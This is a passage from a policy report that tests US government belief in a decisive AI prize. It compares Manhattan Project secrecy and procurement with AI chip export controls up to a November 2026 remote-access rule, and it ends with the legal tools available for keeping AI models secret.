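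All this drew resources from other war programmes, for which the officials making the choices were also responsible. Wellerstein reports that the project took more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. Judged by who bears the burden, this is much better evidence of belief than a rule that falls on private companies, because Roosevelt was giving up some of his own means of winning the war.

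The same officials tried to limit that sacrifice by borrowing silver from the Treasury. One method of separating uranium needed enormous electromagnets, and copper for their coils would have been taken from the shell programme. The first estimate was 6,000 tons of silver, but the total reached about 14,700 tons, which the Manhattan District valued at about $250 million. *Our Hidden Past*, from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that used the silver, puts its value at $600 million. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* dates the withdrawals to between October 1942 and September 1944. All but 67 tons went back after the war, so the loan cost the government little. But even the lower valuation equals about an eighth of the project's whole budget, and other war plants had borrowed only small amounts.

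Officials treated land with similar urgency. The War Department normally bought land directly from its owners. The Manhattan District's *General Land Acquisition CEW* explains that the department wanted to move into the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee at once, so it used condemnation, in which the government takes title and compensates the owner. It acquired about 59,000 acres in the last months of 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At Hanford, an Army colonel had orders to buy half a million acres. Many landowners sued for better prices, and the Atomic Archive history says he settled out of court because time mattered more than money.

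### Secrecy during the war and after it

The project kept its secrets partly by compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their own task required. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) credits the project with pioneering or refining practices that later secret programmes copied. It also reports that the project opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures.

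Newspapers cooperated when Byron Price, who directed the Office of Censorship, asked editors on 28 June 1943 not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission "or any of their equivalents" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Media Censorship*). The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on the blog Restricted Data that this censorship was voluntary, with no fines for violations, and that some large leaks got through. The Office of Censorship already handled every sort of military news, so the request modestly extended an existing system.

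The most unusual measure came after the war, when the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created a category called "restricted data". It covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Under ordinary classification, a document becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. Lawyers later called the 1946 rule "born secret", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Anyone who disclosed the data intending to injure the United States could face up to 20 years in prison or, if a jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death.

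The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled much more than information. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all plants able to produce it in quantity. It revoked, with compensation, patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and it forbade Americans to help produce such material abroad. It also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

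Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the bomb, and the Act cut them off as well. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a resulting "substantial rift" with Britain. Washington thus accepted damage to its closest alliance to keep a lead, and it would have had little reason to do so if it had seen atomic energy as just another industry.

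Even so, the Act is imperfect evidence that Congress expected lasting dominance. Its first drafts called for releasing information liberally, and the secrecy section was added only in April 1946, while the bill was in committee, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). At the time, a plan bearing the State Department's name relied on international control of atomic materials rather than on secrecy. Officials disagreed over whether to keep the monopoly or trade it away.

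### Which came first, the levers or the money

The procurement powers came slightly before the money. Groves got the AAA authority in September 1942, and the silver began to move in October, as work began on the Tennessee site. Roosevelt gave final approval on 28 December. Earlier that month, the committee overseeing the project had estimated its total cost at about $400 million, according to a passage from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025). The original estimate was about $148 million. Brookings gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, although the Congressional Research Service gives 1946. The government kept the project secret during the wartime spending, and the Atomic Energy Act came after most of the money had been spent.

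The government used these powers alongside its spending, to get scarce goods to the plants it was paying for. It kept them in place as the project's cost grew to more than five times the December 1942 estimate. The Manhattan District's history records that the project never lost its priority, and that President Truman promptly gave Groves his support on taking office in 1945.

A government with a small AI budget and a few new powers could therefore be at the stage Washington had reached in the autumn of 1942. This becomes less plausible with each year that large spending does not follow, since Roosevelt's government went from its first special priority to its heaviest spending in about two years, or four if the later date is used.

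### Encryption and the ordinary reasons for export controls

In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption, a technology that nobody expected to decide a war. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Strong encryption was on the United States Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad.

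The most important limit was on key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992 American firms could readily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French computer scientist used idle workstations to break one in eight days. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

Officials had solid reasons to control encryption exports even without the prospect of a decisive prize. Intelligence agencies wanted to go on reading foreign messages, and police worried about criminals using encryption. Software companies bore most of the cost, since foreign rivals could sell stronger products. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

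The government loosened the controls as the companies' complaints grew. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder export rules. Firms could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

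During the same decade Washington limited exports of fast computers, and raised the permitted speed several times as ordinary machines caught up. So a government that does not believe in a decisive prize may still restrict a valuable American export for years over the objections of its makers. In these cases, though, Washington eased the restrictions once the technology had spread and the commercial cost had become obvious.

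### Priority ratings, permits and preemption in peacetime

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the modern successor to the wartime ratings. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Production Act* (June 2025), agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings on contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, an average of over 350,000 a year. The Defense Department accounted for 84 percent of them. It rates every procurement contract it signs, so a rating is weak evidence of how much officials value the goods.

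The number of rated orders may be higher, since the Defense Department's part of the count is a rough estimate based on its main contracts. One Defense Department agency alone manages over 300,000 rated orders, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*.

Two forms of priority, "DX" ratings and allocation orders, are much rarer. Nearly all rated defence contracts have the ordinary "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of unrated work, according to NDIA's *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, a guide from a defence trade association. Very few programmes get a DX rating, which puts them ahead of DO orders as well. An allocation order goes further than a rating because it lets the government control how companies distribute a scarce good. GAO found only one in the seven years. It covered medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and officials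 used it to make two companies sell face masks to the government.

US administrations also often declare that an industry matters to national defence. President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act to put $250 million into making electric heat pumps. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists Trump's uses of the same funding powers for minerals in March 2025 and for natural gas in April 2026, when he found gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas capacity essential to national defence.

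Presidents and Congress have sped up permits for the same sorts of project. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave one federal commission exclusive authority to approve gas terminals on land and let it set the timetable for other agencies' reviews. A 2015 law known as FAST-41 created a federal council to coordinate permits for large infrastructure projects, and the council added mining to its list in 2021. Trump's minerals order of March 2025 told agencies to find mining projects they could approve immediately. These measures had obvious supporters in the industries concerned and in places that expected jobs.

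The 2005 law also overrode state authority over where terminals could go, and Congress has often done the same in other industries. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local rules that effectively prevent a company from offering telecommunications services. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped most states from taxing internet access, at first for three years. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Legislators wanted one national market and companies wanted one set of rules, which is enough to explain both laws without a race for dominance.

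### Which forms were rare

Most of these powers have both an everyday version and an extreme one, so the version a state uses reveals more about its belief in a decisive AI prize than its choice of power does.

| Lever | Everyday form | Rare form |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | A DO rating on a defence contract | One official's standing authority to issue the top rating; directives that override every other order |
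| Export controls | Licences, speed limits and key-length limits | A ban on sharing even with wartime allies |
| Secrecy | Classifying the government's own documents | Information secret from creation, whoever produces it |
| Land and permits | Condemnation for roads and pipelines; faster federal reviews | Work on a vast site before final approval of the project |
| Preemption | One national rule for telecoms or internet taxes | None in the bomb programme |

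The atomic bomb programme differed most from ordinary technologies in its secrecy. According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes to set up a programme restricting the spread of information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a minor exception, since it lets the government keep individual patent applications secret but leaves the rest of a technology open. Preemption and faster permits are so routine that adopting them for AI should barely change an estimate of what officials believe.

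### The limits of a wartime yardstick

The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to AI because the government was the bomb's only customer. The Congressional Research Service made this point in 2009 about proposals for a Manhattan Project for energy, since the private sector would be the ultimate buyer of any new energy technology. AI is closer to energy in this respect because companies build it with investors' money and sell it to the public. A president who believed firmly in a decisive AI prize might therefore see no need to fund AI development or to lend it government materials, the way the Treasury lent silver to the Manhattan Project.

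Private funding explains a small government budget well, but it explains the lack of secrecy less well, because private money does nothing to keep a rival from learning how the technology works. In 1946 Congress chose public ownership and secrecy by law for atomic energy, rather than leaving it to industry and relying on companies to guard their own discoveries. Officials who felt the same way about AI would have reason to restrict what companies publish or sell, even if they were happy to let those companies fund the work. They would also face resistance that Groves never met, from companies with shareholders, foreign customers and many employees who could take their knowledge elsewhere.

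The war itself is harder to allow for. Roosevelt already had a priority system and a censorship office for the rest of the war effort, and a public that accepted rationing was unlikely to object to a few more restrictions. A government with the same belief in peacetime might adopt much weaker measures. The 1946 Act suggests that strong measures were still possible after the fighting stopped, but Congress passed it within a year of Hiroshima, when the bomb's power had already been proven.

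The two yardsticks also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Millions of priority ratings and decades of laws on trade, permits and taxes show what governments do when they don't believe in a decisive prize. The American record has only the atomic bomb programme to show what they do when they believe in one, so any claim that believers usually take a given step assumes that the officials of 1942 were typical.

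## Export controls on AI chips

AI chips are the most promising place to look for signs that a state believes in a decisive AI prize, although the encryption controls of the 1990s show that a limit on chip sales is not in itself such a sign. Companies need many thousands of these chips to train a leading model, American firms design the best ones, and rivals have struggled to match them. If the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, few steps would matter more than keeping the chips from its closest rival. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this reasoning to strategic planners, who expect the winner to found a "hundred-year dynasty".

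An official who thought this way would want strict controls and would keep them even when they hurt. The US government imposed a ban in October 2022, extended it several times, retreated from parts of it, and then suddenly tightened it in November 2026.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A seller needs a licence from the Bureau to send a listed product to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses.

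Whether a chip is on the list depends on its performance. The Bureau's main measure, *total processing performance* (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

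Fixed limits encourage chipmakers to design chips that fall just below them. The 2022 rule also considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. After the Bureau replaced that test in 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20, which has a TPP of less than 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

The Bureau sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse an application unless they have a strong reason to approve it, which amounts to a ban. Under *case-by-case review*, they start without that presumption. The Bureau can open or close a market by moving a chip from one policy to the other, without changing the list.

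A Chinese company could avoid a rule based on destination by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere, so other rules apply to the buyer. Sales to any firm with a parent company in a D:5 country need a licence wherever the firm operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May. The Entity List names foreign firms that sellers may not supply without a licence. End-use rules restrict sales for certain purposes, such as building a supercomputer. Because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, a further rule extends American control to goods made abroad with American technology.

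Until November 2026, these rules left a large gap. A Chinese firm could not buy the best Nvidia chips, but it could legally rent time over the internet on chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

Smuggling has been another way round the controls. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million chips. One of their clues is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records goods by country of origin while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers that need no licence. But the servers passing through Malaysia and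 Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers.

### From the first ban to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, traces the controls to a conclusion by President Joe Biden's National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. *Scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, had persuaded the Council. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports Miller's account and argues that the later extensions came from hopes of reaching superintelligence first.

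The October 2023 extension closed the loophole Nvidia had used and added more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to more chip-making tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip.

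The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It set up tiered licensing for the whole world. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and a new control covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had 120 days to comply, but in May, days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, reports that industry, partners and allies objected at the time.

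In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because a buyer might put the chip in a supercomputer. By July officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August they agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20's return was part of a deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China chips much weaker than the best ones would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

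In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The sales came with conditions:

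- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number of that chip shipped to customers in the United States.
- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, which is a weaker form of proposals to give American buyers first claim on chips.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

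Because of the testing rule, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the government charges 25 percent when they arrive. Brookings notes that some commentators consider the charge an illegal licence fee.

The Bureau said the January rule was needed to maintain American "technological superiority". Officials had defended the earlier bans in much the same language, so the stated reason for a chip rule is weak evidence of what they expect from AI.

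### The rule of November 2026

A rule on remote access had been in preparation for months. In August 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3, the Bureau was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) said officials were expected to share a draft with industry as soon as September. No rule became public until a political crisis in November.

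On 3 November the Democrats swept the midterm elections, amid anger over new data centres and the influence of technology companies. Within a week, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American chips to Chinese customers. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, it then emerged that the Commerce Department had reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau. The department had also delayed for months putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed it to act.

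Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was finishing its AI remote access rule at about that time, and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule within days, just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Its unusually frank press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

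The rule took effect on 19 November. Its central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, each with the same TPP as an H200, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as one, to stop customers from avoiding the threshold by splitting their work across several sites. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

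The rule also restores licence requirements that had lapsed in practice with the diffusion rule. It adds them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw an unusually high risk that chips would be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories and formally withdraw most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

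The Bureau issued the rule as "interim final", which let it skip the usual notice and comment period. Agencies often do this in emergencies, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule refers to stopping companies from countries of concern from training "advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence. Trump's renaming order had already required that term, so its use shows nothing about what the drafters expected from the technology.

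Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau was already working on the rule by August, so the scandal explains its timing better than its existence. But the administration had known about the gap for months and closed it the week after a public embarrassment. That gives it an ordinary political motive and makes the rule weaker evidence of belief in a decisive AI prize.

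On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, hours after Trump called for it. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, quotes Trump as saying that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and as urging Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export control compliance. Members of Congress were furious, according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026), and went ahead with hearings.

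### Who has paid for the controls

The first losses fell on Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025. It told investors that it had lost $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Sales to China had made up about $17 billion, or 13 percent, of its revenue in the previous financial year. Nvidia still went on setting sales records because demand elsewhere was growing so fast.

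The November rule has moved some of the burden to Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries there. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans.

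Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, allies that are deeply involved in making chips, cannot plan around a policy that Washington keeps reversing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that unilateral controls also let foreign competitors take the business that American firms give up.

None of this required the officials who write the rules to give up much, but China's rare earth controls did. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and machine tools. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping licence rules for rare earths, which threatened American factories and weapons makers. Trump and Xi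 met at the end of October. The Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the ownership rule aside for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October rules too.

The Treasury spends little on the policy. In fiscal 2024 the Bureau's budget was about $191 million, which had to cover every controlled export from machine tools to shotguns. Nvidia's H20 write-off was more than 23 times that amount. The government also takes 25 percent of H200 sales, so the restriction now brings in revenue. Anyone who wants to restore the full ban must persuade the Treasury to give up that money.

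### What stricter or looser controls would do

Officials can accept costs only for effects they expect, so it matters how much difference the controls could make. Rhodium Group compares two policies by the *compute gap* under each, defined as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, but only through the giant American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the remote-access rule, stop the smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense without closing the unregulated routes. The largest unknown is how fast China can increase its own chip production.

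| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the American lead in 2027 would be about six- or sevenfold, so strict enforcement roughly doubles it within a year or so. Its effect by 2030 depends heavily on Chinese factories. An official who thinks AI will settle the balance of power in the next two years should care most about the 2027 figures, while one who expects slow change will look to 2030, when the benefit is less certain.

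The table also allows a rough test of Huang's argument that strict controls push China to build its own industry sooner. Even if strict controls bring fast Chinese growth and sales bring slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy, and strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027. On these estimates, the case for selling has to rest on something other than the size of the gap, such as money or leverage.

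A country's lead in installed chips does not measure its lead in AI ability. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which built competitive models with less computing power by using more efficient methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that computing power still matters, because the country with more of it can also run more of the experiments that lead to efficient methods. The Hudson Institute's David Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

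Rhodium expects a muddled outcome in which neither scenario happens in full, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers will stop Washington from committing itself.

### The dispute over the H200

The decision to loosen export controls on the H200 chip is the hardest to reconcile with a belief in a decisive AI prize. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said, "We are literally handing away our advantage". Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

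The Brookings article accepts that the decision would be a mistake if superintelligence were near. This condition comes from Sullivan, who had argued with Tal Feldman that chip policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they wrote, the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as tightly as it can enforce. Brookings thought in February 2026 that progress had levelled off, and that controls would therefore only shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese firms. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, by a group of law and economics scholars, also treats disagreement about timing as central to the debate.

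That reading of AI progress has not lasted. By December Rhodium was saying that full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, "may be nearing". The conditional argument still helps interpret what officials did in December 2025. A president who agreed with Brookings about the pace of AI would have had good reason to sell chips, and selling would fit a low estimate of the chance of a decisive prize.

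Huang and other defenders of the sales argue instead that China will build its own industry if it cannot buy American chips, and that selling keeps it dependent. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* had already listed the hope of locking other countries into American technology among the assumptions behind US policy early in 2025. The argument has some force in a slow contest, where for many years Washington could threaten to cut off supplies. The threat would matter much less in a short race for a decisive prize, because a rival that had already won with American chips would no longer need them.

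Dependence on American chips may not bring the influence that its defenders expect. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that Chinese models can spread by running on American chips abroad. Critics quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* worry that American companies may be financing the Chinese AI that will make them obsolete.

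Supporters and opponents of the controls both have money at stake. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Huang spent years courting Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling in China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, told the government in 2025 that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage" and urged it to tighten the controls at once. Anthropic also argues that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. That argument should make strict chip controls appeal even to a believer who fears catastrophe and wants no one to rush.

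The algebra from earlier in the report gives a rough upper limit on how much officials valued the prize when they approved the sale. Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year. If officials expected sales on that scale, the government's 25 percent share would be $12.5 billion. Suppose they also thought the sales would lower the American chance of winning by one percentage point. Then they valued the prize, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist, at less than $12.5 billion divided by 0.01, or $1.25 trillion. That is about 4 percent of one year's American output, which is very little for lasting dominance.

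The ceiling on how highly officials valued the prize rises if they also expected the sale to win something from Beijing. If they expected calm over rare earths worth another $12.5 billion, the ceiling would be $2.5 trillion. There is no ceiling if they agreed with Huang that selling chips does no harm to the American lead, because they would then have approved the sale however highly they valued the prize. So the H200 decision is evidence against belief in a decisive prize only to the extent that officials thought the chips would help China catch up. The conditions they attached, especially the limit of half the American volume, suggest they saw some danger.

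### How much belief the chip record shows

The October 2022 ban is better evidence of state belief than anything that came after it. Biden's officials adopted it before the excitement over ChatGPT, and about two years before official bodies began calling for a race to AGI, so they were not acting to match their own rhetoric. If Miller is right, they acted because they thought AI progress would depend on chips. But the ban required little sacrifice from them at the time, and military concern is enough to explain it. Advanced chips help to design weapons and break codes, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes advocates of controls who think it prudent to limit access even at rising economic cost, simply because computing power could affect future military balances. Cold War governments controlled computers for similar reasons.

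The diffusion rule would have required a much larger sacrifice, since it angered allies as well as companies. But Biden's team published it in its last week in office, so Trump would have had to deal with the consequences. The rule is therefore better evidence of what Biden's officials thought wise than of how much they were willing to sacrifice for it.

How long each measure lasted depended largely on who was hurt by it.

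| Decision | Direction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most advanced chips for China, October 2022 | Tighter | In force, with extensions |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Tighter | Never enforced; mostly withdrawn in November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Tighter | Reversed after three months |
| Restrictions on firms owned by listed companies, September 2025 | Tighter | Suspended for a year after six weeks |
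| Case-by-case review for the H200, January 2026 | Looser | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tighter | In force, with its first deadline in February 2027 |

The core of the 2022 ban has survived a change of party, four years of lobbying by one of the world's most valuable companies, and Trump's taste for deals. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for chips more powerful than the H200. A government indifferent to AI would probably not have held out this long, although Washington kept its encryption controls for years too. Officials were quicker to relax the surrounding measures. When restricted supplies of rare earths began to hurt the government itself, they suspended the ownership rule within weeks, and Trump approved the H200 a month later. They may have thought that running out of magnets would damage American power more than a few loopholes would, and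 someone who firmly believed in a decisive AI prize could think the same. Such a believer would be expected to use the time to find other suppliers and then restore the restrictions.

The November rule partly fits this pattern. The Bureau issued it days before Trump met Xi, despite a real risk of retaliation, and it closed a route that China's best labs were using. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes it as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. But the rule came when the administration badly needed to look tough on Nvidia, and by early December it had not yet faced its first serious test, the February deadline for data centres.

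The rule also seems inconsistent with the H200 policy, which remains in force. The government now restricts how much computing power a Chinese firm can rent in Malaysia while considering the same firm's applications to install H200s in Beijing. The simplest explanation is that different people made the two choices. Trump approved the H200 and the Commerce Department wrote the terms, whereas the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. If so, the rule is evidence of what Bessent and the Council's staff believe, and weaker evidence of what the president believes, though he could revoke it himself.

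A government that believed in a decisive AI prize could do more, and some of the further steps would cost little. Congress has been considering one, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips are still where they are supposed to be. The government could also stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues note is still legal. It could hire more inspectors, since every other control depends on somebody checking. Doubling the Bureau's 2024 budget would have cost less than 5 percent of what Nvidia wrote off on the H20. A government that thought its lasting dominance depended on these chips probably would not have waited for a scandal to start policing them.

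## Secrecy, classification and controls on AI models

Chip controls hinder a rival that has to train its own models, but they do far less against one that steals a finished model, which is a large computer file. Officials who restrict chips because they expect a decisive AI prize should therefore also want to stop models and research from leaking. American law has several tools for keeping technical knowledge secret, but Congress and federal agencies designed them for weapons, government documents and industrial equipment, and none automatically covers a model that a private company builds with its own money.

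### What the law can keep secret

Classification, the best-known tool, restricts information marked confidential, secret or top secret to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They can classify a company's work under a defence contract, but not the model it sells to the public. Restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act is an exception because it is secret no matter who produces it. That law would arguably cover a nuclear bomb design written by a model, but not the workings of the model itself.

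Even the Atomic Energy Act is hard to use against private citizens. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts a year and can be renewed. An AI company can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and companies already keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets.

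Export controls reach further into private companies because they cover know-how as well as goods. Under the *deemed export* rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents and anything already public, such as a published paper or a model whose weights anyone can download. It also doesn't apply to technology that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not restricted, which includes model weights because the government never enforced the diffusion rule.

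The Bureau can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia over the H20 chip in 2025, and it also used a letter to Anthropic to try to control an AI model.

### What secrecy would gain and what it would cost

Theft can quickly erase a lead in an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead of a rival, and a rival that can steal the leader's newest model never falls that far behind. They describe a five-level cybersecurity scale, where a company at the top level could withstand the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four. A rival can also close part of the gap without breaking in, through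 *distillation*, which means training its own model on a better model's answers.

Secrecy could be worth a great deal to officials who believe in the prize. Suppose they think effective secrecy would raise the United States' chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent by preventing the theft of its models. By the algebra used earlier, if they rejected it to avoid a net cost of $60 billion, they would be valuing the prize at less than $300 billion, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't exist.

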